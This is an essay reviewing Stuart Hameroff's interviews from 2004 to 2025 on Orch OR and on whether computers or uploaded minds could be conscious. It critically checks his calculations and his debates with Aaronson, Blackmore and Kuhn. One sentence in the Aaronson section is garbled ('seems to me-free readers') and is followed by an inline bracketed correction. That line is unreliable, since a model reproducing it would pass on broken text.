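# Stuart Hameroff's interviews on computers, AI and consciousness

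## What Hameroff believed about computers before and after he met Penrose

Stuart Hameroff is an American anesthesiologist, now an emeritus professor at the University of Arizona, who argues that no ordinary computer can be conscious. He and the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose proposed the theory of orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), which holds that moments of consciousness are quantum events inside the brain's neurons. He has explained and defended the theory in interviews for more than twenty years.

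The interviews use several technical terms. A microtubule is a hollow tube, 25 nanometers across, that cells build from the protein tubulin. Microtubules give a cell its shape and pull the chromosomes apart when it divides. The hard problem is the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of why brain activity comes with experience at all. A philosophical zombie is an imagined being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. In superposition, a quantum system is in several possible states at once. Something is non-computable if no step-by-step procedure a computer could follow will produce it. A classical computer is any machine that uses ordinary digital logic, from a pocket calculator to the data centers that run today's language models.

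### A computer inside every neuron

Hameroff began as a believer in computation. As a medical student in the early 1970s, he worked in a cancer laboratory, where he watched microtubules pull chromosomes apart and wondered what guided them. In *Consciousness, Microtubules, & ‘Orch OR’*, Hameroff (2014) recalls that he was learning about logic gates at the time and began to wonder whether microtubules were computers too. In the 1980s, he and several engineers and physicists modeled this idea. Each tubulin has a dipole, a slight separation of electric charge, which can point one of two ways. If these directions represent 0 and 1, and each tubulin updates according to its neighbors' states, the microtubule wall becomes a cellular automaton, a grid of simple units that computes by local rules. In the model, patterns of dipoles could compute and "learn", but this did not show that real tubulins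 follow those rules.

Hameroff turned this work into a book, *Ultimate Computing* (1987), which its publisher still advertises with the prospect of a "merger of mind and machine". The physics was wholly classical. As the podcaster Nikola Danaylov (2013) describes it in *Dr. Stuart Hameroff*, the book closed with large arrays of microtubules into which people could download their consciousness to preserve it. Hameroff imagined the arrays in orbit and called them lifeboats. He republished the chapter through the Lifeboat Foundation (2009), with a sketch of how to build the arrays by mass-producing tubulin with genetic methods and letting it assemble itself. So in 1987 he thought that a mind could move into something manufactured. He wanted to make it from protein, but the classical model didn't require that, because if a microtubule works by flipping bits according to rules, a chip can follow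 the same rules.

His quarrel with the AI researchers of the late 1980s was about arithmetic. They estimated the brain's capacity by treating each neuron as a unit:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ synapses each × 10² signals a second = 10¹⁶ operations a second for a brain.

Hameroff went inside the neuron:

10⁹ tubulins × 10⁷ switches a second = 10¹⁶ operations a second for one neuron.

Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives 10²⁷ for the whole brain, a hundred billion times the AI estimate. That gap is between 36 and 37 doublings, so if computers double in speed every two years, the correction postpones a machine equal to the brain by about 73 years. It does not show that such a machine is impossible, and at that stage Hameroff did not say it was.

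Above all, the comparison assumes that each flip of a tubulin counts as a useful operation. A synaptic signal is known to change the chance that the next neuron will fire. A flip does comparable work only if it depends on the neighboring tubulins in some orderly way and something downstream uses the result. Without that condition, the atoms vibrating in a grain of table salt would count too. The grain has about 10¹⁸ atoms, each vibrating some 10¹² times a second, so it would perform 10³⁰ operations a second, a thousand times Hameroff's estimate for the brain. He also had to assume that all billion tubulins take part, and he took their speed from a theory of how dipoles might oscillate in step.

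His best evidence that something below the synapse matters was the paramecium, a single cell that swims, learns, and finds food and mates without any synapses. He told AI researchers that they should simulate a paramecium before worrying about a brain. This is a fair challenge to anyone who models a neuron as a simple switch, but it is no reason to put the figure at 10¹⁶ rather than, say, 10⁸.

Hameroff has never stopped using this calculation. In April 2025 he repeated it for the podcaster Tam Hunt, in *Stuart Hameroff on Pleasure, Evolution, Microtubules and Consciousness*, and added one for memory. If each of a billion tubulins can be in one of 30 chemical states, a neuron has 30 to the power of a billion possible patterns. (The automatic transcript seems to reverse this, giving a billion to the 30th power.) That is about five billion bits, or 600 megabytes, per neuron. This again assumes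 that the cell can write and read every bit.

### The critic's question

Hameroff changed his mind after a critic, whom he does not name, questioned his theory. In *Research Overview*, a page on his university website, he says the critic asked how processing in microtubules would explain consciousness, even if Hameroff was right that it took place. He tells much the same story elsewhere, though in some versions the critic asked about love, pain and the experience of pink. Hameroff had to admit that he did not know. The objection applies at any processing speed, since 10²⁷ operations a second explain feeling no better than 10¹⁶ do.

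The same critic told him to read Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), which attacks the idea that the mind is a computation. Penrose suggested in the book that consciousness depends on a quantum process in the brain, but he had not identified where in the brain it could happen. Hameroff had a structure in mind but lacked a mechanism, so he wrote to Penrose, and the two met in Oxford in the autumn of 1992. They worked out the first numbers for a joint theory in the spring of 1994, on a trip to the Grand Canyon after a consciousness conference in Tucson.

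### How Orch OR works

The theory starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent system of axioms and rules, if it is strong enough for arithmetic, cannot prove every arithmetical truth, including its own consistency. A computer that derives theorems by fixed rules is such a system. Penrose argues that a mathematician who understands the rules can see that they are consistent, and so knows something the computer cannot prove. If that holds for every such system, mathematical understanding is non-computable, meaning that no program can capture it.

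The known laws of physics are, as far as anyone can tell, computable. Penrose therefore needed a place where known physics is incomplete, and he chose the quantum measurement problem. Quantum theory has one rule by which a system evolves smoothly into superpositions, and another by which a measurement leaves a single state, picked at random. Physicists disagree about what, if anything, physically happens in between. Penrose's proposal is objective reduction: the superposition collapses by itself when it reaches a threshold set by gravity. A mass in two places at once means two slightly different curvatures of space-time, and he takes that to be unstable. On average it lasts for a time

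T = ħ/E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The more mass is displaced, the sooner the collapse. By the estimate of Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, their main review of the theory, an isolated electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years.

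Penrose also claimed that each collapse comes with a brief moment of experience, and that something non-computable in the geometry of space-time influences the outcome, so it is not random. Neither claim follows from the formula, so a physicist could accept that gravity causes collapse and reject both.

Hameroff supplied the biology. He proposed that the superpositions occur in mobile clouds of electrons in tubulin's ring-shaped amino acids. In his account, signals arriving at the synapses organize, or "orchestrate", the superpositions, and their collapse selects tubulin states that help determine whether the neuron fires. Critics objected that in warm tissue any superposition would be destroyed far too early by decoherence, the loss of quantum behavior.

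Hameroff's clue came from anesthesia. Anesthetic gases abolish consciousness while much other brain activity continues, and the more readily a gas dissolves in something like olive oil, the more potent it is. The gases form no chemical bonds but settle into oily pockets inside proteins, held by weak attractions between electron clouds, which are quantum effects. Hameroff flatly told Hunt that since anesthetics act only by quantum interactions, consciousness must be a quantum interaction too. This doesn't follow, because all chemistry is quantum and a molecule can block a classical mechanism by sticking to it. Still, the way anesthetics bind makes the oily pockets of proteins a sensible place to look. Researchers disagree about which proteins matter, with most favoring those in the cell membrane and Hameroff favoring tubulin.

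### Checking the numbers

Brain waves at about 40 cycles a second often accompany consciousness, so Hameroff and Penrose first set T at 25 milliseconds. That gives E_G = 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ / 0.025 = 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules. To convert this energy into a number of tubulins, they assumed that each atomic nucleus shifts by about its own size. A carbon nucleus then contributes Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of the nucleus and a is its radius. With their value for the radius, this is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so the event needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin weighs as much as about 9,000 carbon atoms, so that many nuclei would make up 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. They published 2 × 10¹⁰, which is close enough for an estimate of this kind.

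Answering a critic in the review, Hameroff and Penrose put E_G for the same event at 10⁻²⁹ joules, which is more than two thousand times too high. By their own formula, a superposition with that energy would last about 10 microseconds.

Hameroff and Penrose assumed that 0.1 percent of the billion tubulins in a neuron take part in a conscious moment, which gave them an estimate of 20,000 neurons. Hameroff was delighted, because neuroscientists had guessed that a conscious moment involves tens of thousands. But Penrose had borrowed the 0.1 percent from superconductors, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Assuming 1 percent would give 2,000 neurons, and 0.01 percent would give 200,000.

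By 2014 they were also considering much faster collapses. Microtubules appeared to resonate at around 10 megahertz, and Hameroff wrote that a superposition now had to survive for only 10⁻⁷ seconds, which put the theory "on firm ground". The review gives both 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ seconds (one cycle at 10 megahertz lasts 10⁻⁷). The shorter time has a price, which appears if the original assumptions stay fixed and E_G grows in step with the number of tubulins:

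| T | E_G (joules) | Tubulins needed | Neurons, at 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 2.1 × 10⁻³⁴ | 10⁹ | 1,000 |
| 25 milliseconds | 4.2 × 10⁻³³ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ seconds | 1.05 × 10⁻²⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 billion |
| 10⁻⁸ seconds | 1.05 × 10⁻²⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 50 billion |

The last row comes to half the brain. Hameroff and Penrose give a billion neurons, or one percent of the brain, which requires about 5 percent of the tubulins in each neuron to take part, fifty times the share they assumed before. They also remark that in a fully coherent superposition the energy may grow with the square of the mass, in which case 10⁻⁷ seconds would require only about ten million neurons. The theory's central quantity therefore changes by a factor of 500 depending on a question they leave open, and they do call their numbers "extremely rough".

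Fast collapses don't by themselves explain the slow brain waves. The review explains these waves as beats, the slow oscillations that two nearly equal frequencies produce together. For example, 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz differ by 40 cycles a second. The figures in Hameroff's interview with Hunt are 10.000 and 10.004 megahertz, which would beat at 4,000 cycles a second. Hameroff may have misspoken, or the transcript may be wrong, but the review's figures are the ones to use.

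### The objection to the Gödel argument

All of this physics is meant to accommodate something non-computable in the mind, and the only argument that the mind contains such a thing is the one from Gödel. The standard reply dates back to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. It holds that Gödel's theorem limits a machine that follows one consistent set of rules and never errs, and that since people err, machines shouldn't be held to a higher standard.

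In *Can computers become conscious?* (2016), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued to Penrose in person, at a symposium in Minnesota, that a program could use whatever fallible process Aaronson himself uses to guess whether a mathematical system is consistent. He is confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent and fairly confident about standard set theory, but if one of the more extravagant axioms about infinite sets is added, his answer is "Beats me."

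Penrose answered that he meant the ability to move from a system one already trusts to a stronger one that this trust implies, and had never meant a mystical power to see consistency. But a program can also take that step by adding the statement that the old system is consistent, and it can then repeat the process. Penrose's argument therefore has to claim that people know, without following any rule, how far the repetition can safely go. Aaronson told a commenter that people can be wrong about this. Penrose also holds that mathematicians as a community converge on the truth. Aaronson thought a community of robots might converge just as untidily. Penrose told him he had misunderstood, and they then ran out of time. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) found a second Gödel argument in Penrose's later book *Shadows of the Mind*, which he considered more interesting than the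 first and widely ignored.

In his talk that day, Penrose argued from evolution instead. He said natural selection could not have given our ancestors an algorithm for higher mathematics, because such an algorithm would not have helped them escape predators. Natural selection must have given them a general capacity to understand. That may well be right, but the general capacity could itself be an algorithm.

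Aaronson's other objection seems to me-free readers of the debate the harder one to meet.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "Aaronson's other objection is harder to meet."]

Even if the brain could solve problems that no computer can, he said, a device with that power would seem just as "robotic" as an ordinary computer, so why would it feel anything? The critic's question also applies to Orch OR. How would collapse in microtubules explain love or pain? Hameroff and Penrose answer that experience is a basic feature of the universe, like mass or charge, and that it comes with every collapse. This is a postulate, and someone who believes that computation is conscious could adopt one just like it.

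Hameroff commented on Aaronson's blog post. He accused AI researchers of dodging the hard problem and pointed out that nobody had got a simulation of a worm's 302 neurons to behave like a worm, but he did not defend the Gödel argument. Aaronson agreed that neurons are probably complicated, but said that only new, non-computable physics would prevent a computer from simulating them. His reply separates the argument about complexity from the argument about computability, which Hameroff tends to combine. The paramecium and the 10¹⁶ calculation show, at most, that simulating the brain would take a lot of computing power.

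### What the theory implies for machines

If Orch OR is right, a classical computer cannot be conscious, however fast it runs and whatever its program. Its bits are always definitely 0 or 1, so it never builds up an organized superposition that could collapse. Collapses occur in a chip's matter, as they do everywhere, but Hameroff and Penrose regard these as random flickers without meaning or thought.

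The two arguments differ on how such a machine would behave. If understanding is non-computable, a classical computer should sooner or later fail at something people can do. If the only obstacle is the hard problem, it might do everything a person does without being conscious, which would make it a philosophical zombie. An impressive machine would therefore count against Penrose's argument from Gödel but not against the argument from experience.

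A machine could qualify as conscious by meeting the conditions that the review sets for brains. It would need a superposition that carries information and computes with it, shielded from its surroundings until enough mass was displaced to cause collapse. By the arithmetic above, that means shielding about eight billionths of a gram of carbon for 25 milliseconds, or two milligrams for 10⁻⁷ seconds. A standard quantum computer does not qualify merely by using superpositions, because its calculation ends when someone measures it, and the result has the usual randomness. In his reply to Aaronson, Hameroff allowed that consciousness "could be implemented artificially", even if no computer could simulate it. Aaronson asked whether Hameroff was conceding that the brain's physics is computable, but the two claims are compatible because a built device would undergo the collapse, while a simulation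 would only calculate it.

These conditions do not mention carbon, and the review even discusses the possibility of conscious creatures on the surface of neutron stars. Yet Hameroff told Hunt in 2025 that he doubted silicon could ever be conscious. He now puts his hopes in quantum computers made of organic molecules, a much narrower requirement than the one he and Penrose published.

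## Susan Blackmore's interview and other printed interviews of the 2000s

The British psychologist Susan Blackmore (2005) interviewed twenty-one philosophers and scientists, including Hameroff and Penrose, for *Conversations on Consciousness*. According to Publishers Weekly, she began the interviews for a radio series that never happened. She held them at conferences in Arizona and Antwerp and in homes and laboratories in Oxford and San Diego. They span at least three years, because one interviewee, the biologist Francisco Varela, died in 2001, and she met Francis Crick in 2004. Hameroff probably spoke to her in Arizona, since he worked in Tucson and helped run the consciousness conferences there, but the publisher's descriptions of the book give no place or date for his interview.

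Blackmore opened each conversation by asking why consciousness is such a difficult problem. She also asked nearly everyone whether zombies could exist, which exasperated Varela, who told her that such problems were invented. She presumably asked Hameroff too, but this account of his chapter relies on the passages that she and her reviewers quoted, which don't include his answer. He gave his views on zombies in two other interviews that decade, in 2004 and 2009.

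### A brain that is a quantum computer

Oxford University Press listed the chapter as "Consciousness is quantum coherence in the microtubules". In *The mind boggles*, a newspaper article about the book, Blackmore (2006) recalled that Hameroff was amazed at putting patients to sleep every day and waking them up again, and that he wondered where they go.

*Conversations on Consciousness*, Astra Bryant's (2006) student commentary on Susan Blackmore's book, quotes Hameroff as saying that microtubules were excellent candidates for quantum computation because nerve cells might isolate them from their surroundings. He added his usual argument from anesthesia and concluded that microtubules "might be quantum computers". He did not deny to Blackmore that the brain is a computer.

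Penrose's interview, which Bryant also quotes, seems to contradict this, since Penrose says that understanding lies outside computation. The two statements are consistent only if "quantum computer" means something unusual. A standard quantum computer can solve some problems far faster than a classical one, but a classical computer with enough time and memory can calculate anything a quantum computer can. If microtubules were standard quantum computers, the mind would still be computable. Reconciling the two statements therefore depends on Penrose's special form of collapse. Penrose told Blackmore that he had arrived at quantum mechanics by elimination, because he had found no other place in physics for non-computability, and admitted that this was a weak argument.

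Blackmore also asked what happens to consciousness after death. Hameroff answered that the quantum information in the microtubules leaks out into the universe, where it is held together by entanglement, a link between quantum systems that can persist over any distance. In *Conversations on Consciousness*, the KRAB Archive's review of the book, Blackmore then asks "Is this the soul?" and Hameroff replies "Why not." A blog's copy of the exchange, *Is this the soul?* (2009), gives both lines to Hameroff. If the review is right, this is the only place in the quoted passages where she pressed him. Under Orch OR, the surviving information would not be conscious, because Hameroff said that it never collapses and his theory requires a collapse for every conscious moment. He compared the surviving information to dreams and the subconscious.

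Reviewers differed on how hard Blackmore pushed her interviewees in general. Shannon Vallor, quoted on Blackmore's website, wished in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* that Blackmore had been aggressive more often.

### Blackmore's own view of the theory

Blackmore had been much harsher in print. In February 2003 the BBC broadcast *The Day I Died*, a documentary about near-death experiences in which Hameroff explained his theory and she appeared as the skeptic. The program infuriated her. In *Near-Death Experiences on TV* (Blackmore, 2004), she accused its makers of presenting an unworkable theory as established science.

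Blackmore argued that Orch OR does not address the hard problem, because quantum computing would only add another layer of complexity to the brain. This is nearly the same objection that had made Hameroff give up on classical computation. She does not believe in the hard problem herself, and told The Psychologist in 2007 that she sided with the philosopher Daniel Dennett and that it was nonsense to suppose we might all have evolved as zombies. But since Hameroff does believe in it and rejects computational theories for failing to solve it, she was entitled to hold his theory to the same standard.

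Her biological objections vary in strength. She pointed out that microtubules occur in almost all plant and animal cells. That alone proves little, since every cell also has a membrane, and neurons use theirs to fire. She also wrote that many anesthetics do not affect microtubules, and that drugs that damage microtubules seem not to affect consciousness. The last point would be serious evidence if those drugs reach the brain's microtubules and damage them enough, but she did not discuss whether they do.

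Blackmore also summarized a harder problem, raised by the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland. Microtubules have to be isolated to stay in superposition, yet they also have to influence neurons and one another. Hameroff's answer to the point about other cells makes this problem worse, because it makes the difference between a brain and a plant depend on the isolation that Grush and Churchland doubted. In The Daily Grail's online interview *The Quantum Mind of Stuart Hameroff*, he said that only the brain arranges enough microtubules in isolation to reach the threshold quickly. He said a paramecium might have one conscious moment an hour, if it could stay isolated that long.

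The Daily Grail interview is undated but probably from 2005. It mentions Christof Koch's 2004 book *The Quest for Consciousness* and recent criticism by Michael Shermer, whose column on the theory appeared in *Scientific American* in January 2005.

Blackmore reported in 2006 that nobody else she talked to for the book shared Hameroff and Penrose's enthusiasm. That is a fair measure of how isolated they were, though she chose the interviewees.

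### Toasters, candle flames and Mary

Hameroff gave his fullest explanation of why computation is not enough for consciousness in *Naughty Quantum Robot!*, an interview with the comic website ObjectMonkey. He mentioned a conference two months away, in April 2004, so the interview took place around February.

He began by asking why computation should produce consciousness. People have always compared the mind to the latest technology, he said, first to a telegraph switching circuit, later to a hologram and now to a computer. He expected the quantum computer to be next, and his own theory makes that comparison. He said that his toaster and thermostat compute, but he did not believe that either was conscious.

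An AI researcher would reply that consciousness emerges once computation becomes complex enough. Hameroff accepted that new properties can emerge from simple interactions, as a candle flame or a hurricane does, but said that none of these examples is conscious and that nobody has predicted a threshold at which consciousness would appear. The first objection is weak, because nobody claims that every emergent property is consciousness. The second is better, because a theory is hard to test if it doesn't specify how much complexity is needed. Orch OR does include a numerical threshold for collapse, but it is a threshold for experience only by assumption.

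He then imagined a simulation of every neuron, synapse and molecule in the brain, and asked why it should be conscious. "It might," he said, but to think so was a supposition for lack of a better idea. In early 2004 he treated machine consciousness through simulation as unsupported but did not call it impossible.

Hameroff was more combative with the Daily Grail, where he called AI "naked, haughty and pretentious" on the subject of consciousness. He also denied that experience is a kind of information. He used the philosopher Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who knows everything about color vision but has never seen color. Some physicalists say that she merely gains new information when she first sees it, a claim Hameroff called a "bait and switch".

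If he is right, experience involves more than processing information, which rules out the usual computational theories. But Mary could know everything about the quantum states of her own microtubules and still be surprised by red. Hameroff's suggestion that quantum information "may confer" experience does not explain her surprise. If the Mary argument works at all, it works against every physical explanation, so it gives no reason to prefer microtubules to chips.

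The wellness author Deepak Chopra interviewed Hameroff on March 27, 2010. Beliefnet printed the opening and sent readers to *The Washington Post* for the rest. In the opening, Chopra presents Hameroff's theory as an alternative to the view that consciousness emerges from complex computation. Hameroff does not speak in this part.

### Which machines might be conscious

ObjectMonkey asked whether quantum computers would ever be conscious. Hameroff said that those then planned would not be, because they would use superpositions of electrons. Electrons have so little mass that someone would measure the result long before the superposition collapsed by itself. A single isolated electron would take 10 million years, he said, where the 2014 review has thousands. At the other extreme, he put the time for a one-kilogram superposition at 10⁻³⁷ seconds, too fast to notice. (The method he and Penrose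 used for the brain gives about 10⁻¹³ seconds for a kilogram of carbon, which is also too fast to notice.)

Hameroff thought a quantum computer made with fullerenes might have enough mass to be conscious. A fullerene is a cage of carbon atoms, and the best-known kind is a ball of sixty. If the assumptions for the brain carry over, a conscious moment every 25 milliseconds would need about 4 × 10¹⁴ carbon nuclei, or seven trillion of these balls, in a single shielded superposition. One conscious moment per second would need about 170 billion balls.

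Hameroff was already interested in carbon machines in 2004, two decades before he put his hopes in organic quantum computers. But he gave mass as the reason, and silicon atoms are heavier than carbon atoms, so his reasoning doesn't exclude silicon if engineers could hold enough of it in superposition.

### Zombies in 2009

In the ObjectMonkey interview, Hameroff gave Commander Data, the android on *Star Trek*, as an example of a zombie, and joked that Dennett and Churchland might be zombies too. Five years later he discussed the idea more seriously with Ben Dench (2009) in *Interview with Stuart Hameroff*, which OpEdNews published that November.

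Hameroff had written a blog post about a possible weapon that would turn people into zombies. It would stop their consciousness but leave the computation in their neurons running, perhaps by blocking only quantum effects, or by blocking gamma synchrony, the coordinated brain waves that he links to consciousness. He thought that anesthesia basically does this already, but an anesthetized patient lies still, which makes anesthesia a poor example of a zombie. His other example was a driver who daydreams and steers safely without attending to the road. Hameroff himself said that the driver is still conscious, but of something other than the road.

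He also said that intelligence and consciousness have little to do with each other. His example was an overwhelming toothache, which is an intense experience with hardly any thought. When Dench suggested that a sophisticated computer could, conversely, have a lot of intelligence and no consciousness, Hameroff replied, "Exactly."

But when they came to zombies in Chalmers's strict sense, indistinguishable from people, he hesitated. He told Dench that they were possible in principle but perhaps impossible in fact, because consciousness would almost certainly improve intelligence. (He had changed his mind about zombies by 2025.) His argument runs roughly like this:

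1. Conscious choices contain something non-computable.
2. An opponent that only computes cannot predict a non-computable choice.
3. When predator meets prey, the animal that the other cannot predict will win.
4. A conscious animal will therefore outdo a similar animal without consciousness, so a perfect zombie is unlikely.

The first premise is Penrose's, and it depends on the disputed argument from Gödel. The second is false as it stands. If an animal always runs left except on rare occasions that no program can compute, its behavior is non-computable, but a predator that always guesses left will nearly always be right.

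The third premise has a different problem, because tossing a coin would serve the prey just as well as a non-computable choice. If the prey must run left or right and tosses a fair coin to decide, the predator guesses correctly half the time, whatever method it uses, even a non-computable one. An ordinary computer with a source of random noise can make the same random choice. Hameroff said that without non-computable processes the contest would be like tic-tac-toe, with an inevitable result. But in tic-tac-toe two careful players draw, and a player who makes odd moves just to be unpredictable tends to lose. Consciousness would have to make choices better as well as harder to predict, and he gave no reason why non-computable choices would be better in a chase.

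As evidence, he cited mice that lack the gene for connexin 36, a protein that forms gap junctions, the direct channels between neighboring neurons. In his "conscious pilot" model, gamma synchrony moves around the brain through these channels. The mice survived and behaved, but with cognitive impairments and, he said, no gamma synchrony. He added, "Maybe they're zombie mice." But gap junctions also carry ordinary electrical signals, so removing them could impair a mouse's cognition whether or not it affected the animal's experience, and no one has an independent test for the effect on experience.

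The weapon in his blog post is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. In Orch OR, collapses help to decide whether neurons fire, so blocking them should change the victims' behavior, at least a little. Hameroff can keep both ideas if the weapon leaves only the computable part of the brain's activity intact, but its victims would then be impaired, like his mice, rather than zombies in Chalmers's sense.

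Even if every premise were true, the argument would not predict that an unconscious machine must be less capable than a person. It compares two similar animals, one of which has an extra advantage. A computer differs from a brain in speed, memory and much else, and could outperform a person without that advantage. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and its win can be explained without assuming it was conscious. To establish a limit on machines, Hameroff would have to show that some useful task cannot be done without non-computable steps. He named no such task to Dench, and his "Exactly" suggests the opposite.

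He did expect the brain to be hard to match. He said he had made himself "anathema to AI" with his estimate of a single neuron's computing power, but the figures behind it varied. In 2004 he swapped his usual factors, multiplying 10⁷ tubulins by 10⁹ switches a second, and still got 10¹⁶. With Dench he used 10⁷ to 10⁸ tubulins, wavered between nanosecond and megahertz switching, and arrived at 10¹⁵. At one megahertz, those tubulins would give only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ switches a second.

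Hameroff was about to take the argument to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em," he told Dench. According to The New Atlantis (2009), at the summit he classed pattern recognition and similar abilities, which a machine could share, as the easy, nonconscious part of cognition.

### Uploading

Hameroff still liked the idea of moving a mind into something artificial. He told ObjectMonkey in 2004 that an advanced civilization might transfer consciousness into fullerene quantum computers when the body died, perhaps to operate robots. He added that this would be unnecessary if consciousness persists in the universe anyway.

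In 2009 Hameroff returned to the last chapter of *Ultimate Computing*, which describes downloading consciousness into orbiting arrays of microtubules. He told Dench that only gravity would limit the size of such an array, so in orbit its consciousness and intelligence could be nearly infinite. The Lifeboat Foundation was planning space habitats to save humanity. Hameroff thought it would be more efficient to save consciousness alone, since bodies grow old, but he added the condition "if you can download it indeed".

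Orch OR creates difficulties for this plan. Orbit would make the array weightless but would not remove its gravitational self-energy, so a single huge superposition would collapse too fast to notice. The array would have to hold many smaller superpositions, and Hameroff did not explain what would make them one mind.

Copying is also a problem, because no process can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, although the state can be transferred elsewhere if the original is destroyed. If a person's memories are stored in stable, classical arrangements of tubulin, a machine could in principle read and copy them. If they depend on a quantum state, they could be transferred but not backed up. Hameroff did not tell Dench which kind of storage he had in mind.

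## The Closer to Truth interviews with Robert Lawrence Kuhn

Hameroff also discussed the idea of an artificial home for consciousness on the American public television series Closer To Truth. The series' *Meet the Team* page credits Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who has a doctorate in brain research, as creator, writer and host. The series has been on the air since 2000 and has a library of more than 5,000 interviews.

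Hameroff appeared in 2003 on a panel called "Is Consciousness Definable?", with the neuroscientist Christof Koch, the psychiatrist Leslie Brothers and the neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen. His later appearances are harder to date. The University of Arizona's *Clone of Press*, a list of his media work, puts eighteen titles under a heading for interviews filmed at the Tucson consciousness conference in April 2014, but they include the 2003 panel, so the heading can't be right for all of them. The date is firmer for "How Do Human Brains Function?", which the list also dates separately to April 2014, while only the heading dates "Does Brain Make Mind?". "Can Consciousness be Non-Biological?" may be older than the conference, since the series dates other guests' answers to that question to 2011, 2012 and 2014.

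"What do Theories of Consciousness Mean?" almost certainly dates from 2025. Closer To Truth filmed that year's Science of Consciousness conference in Barcelona, featured Hameroff in its coverage, and released a playlist with that title.

### A conscious machine made of carbon

Kuhn (2016) quoted Hameroff's comments to him about machines in *Virtual Immortality*, an essay for *Skeptic* magazine. Kuhn doesn't name the episode, but the answer best fits "Can Consciousness be Non-Biological?" Hameroff asked whether a person's consciousness could be downloaded into an artificial medium, as "the singularity folks" had long promised "without any progress whatsoever". He thought it could if the medium had enough mass in superposition to reach the threshold for collapse in a reasonable time, and he suggested "artificial nanotubes made of carbon fullerenes".

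A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder, so it looks like a tiny microtubule, but the theory's formula depends on mass, not shape. A typical nanotube, 1.4 nanometers wide, has about 160 atoms per nanometer of length, so a 25-millisecond event, which needs 4 × 10¹⁴ carbon nuclei, would require about 2.5 kilometers of nanotube. An engineer could cut the tube into short pieces, but all of them would have to share one shielded superposition.

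These remarks had been in print since 2016 and repeat what Hameroff told ObjectMonkey about fullerenes in 2004. Closer To Truth's *Virtual Immortality*, an updated version of the essay, makes them look more recent by crediting them to a 2024 article. It also turns his question about downloading into an assertion.

In his essay, Kuhn also raises a challenge to any quantum theory of mind. Quantum indeterminacy exists in bricks as well as in brains, so why should it matter especially in brains? Hameroff answers that only organized collapses give rise to rich experience. He told Kuhn that the rest are "protoconscious, undifferentiated moments".

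In a Closer To Truth conversation with Kuhn, the philosopher John Searle attacked the notion of protoconsciousness while arguing against panpsychism, the view that everything has some degree of mind. Searle said that consciousness comes in unified wholes, and asked whether a conscious chair's legs and molecules would each be separately conscious too. Defenders of Orch OR can reply that the boundary falls around whatever collapses together. Searle also asked what "protoconsciousness" means, given that the only consciousness anyone knows is the full kind. Calling it a basic feature of the universe doesn't explain what the word means.

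Searle's view of machines, though, is close to Hameroff's. He told Kuhn that a perfect computer simulation of the brain would be no more conscious than a simulated rainstorm is wet, but that an artificial device could be conscious if it had whatever power in the brain causes consciousness. Searle left it to science to find that power, which Hameroff thinks he has found.

Koch, Hameroff's fellow panelist from 2003, disagreed with him about how much of the brain's detail a computer would have to reproduce to be conscious. In a 2012 interview, Koch told Kuhn that reproducing the relevant relationships among the brain's synapses and wiring would be enough. He thought it unlikely that anyone would have to reproduce the motions of individual molecules, the level at which Hameroff thinks consciousness arises.

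Koch has since changed his mind about computers. Closer To Truth's *AI Consciousness* quotes him in 2024: "Intelligence is computable, but consciousness is not." He now relies on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system constrain one another as a whole. By that measure, a digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. Koch therefore reaches Hameroff's conclusion about today's machines without quantum physics, so proof that digital computers are unconscious would not favor Orch OR over integrated information theory.

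### Kuhn's own view

Kuhn sorts theories of consciousness into families and asks what each would imply. In 2016 he had nine, with quantum consciousness fourth, after three forms of physicalism. Kuhn (2024), in *A Landscape of Consciousness*, describes the much larger review of theories he published that August. His current verdicts on some of the main families are:

| If this is true | Could AI be conscious? | Could a person be uploaded? |
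|---|---|---|
| Materialism | Certain | Yes |
| Non-reductive physicalism | Likely | Likely |
| Quantum theories | Almost certain | Probably |
| Panpsychism | Likely | Probably |
| Dualism | Almost impossible | Mostly no |

The family containing Orch OR does well in the middle column, where Kuhn is asking what is possible in principle for any technology, including quantum computers. His verdict is therefore compatible with Hameroff's view of classical computers, but his reasoning is less so. He argues that quantum mechanics would help because it greatly increases processing power, whereas in Orch OR processing power is irrelevant and a machine needs the right kind of collapse.

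The 2016 essay has a related problem. Kuhn defines quantum consciousness as non-computational, yet says functionalism could apply to it. He describes functionalism as the view that only the activity matters, not whether neural tissue or computer chips carry it out. But no ordinary chip can carry out a non-computable activity. Under Orch OR, the material can vary, but it must be able to support the collapse.

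Kuhn himself guesses that a perfect copy of his brain would be conscious but would not be him. If one copy is possible, so are five, and each would insist that it was Robert Kuhn. He would bet that the copies would be like "super-identical twins", whose experiences diverge from the moment they are made. If someone then destroyed the original brain, his awareness would almost certainly vanish. He calls uploading a pipe dream but says he is not confident.

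If the self were a quantum state that can't be copied, this puzzle wouldn't arise, because the self could never be in five places. But Hameroff can't easily make this argument, because the memory calculation he gave Hunt relies on chemical states of tubulin, which a machine could copy.

### Too warm and too wet

According to Summify's machine-made summary, *What do Theories of Consciousness Mean?*, Hameroff cited two laboratory experiments in the Barcelona interview and accepted that organized quantum processes might occur in non-biological materials. He also criticized integrated information theory for having no grounding in biology. This criticism is awkward because his own threshold for consciousness depends on mass and time, which are not specific to biology.

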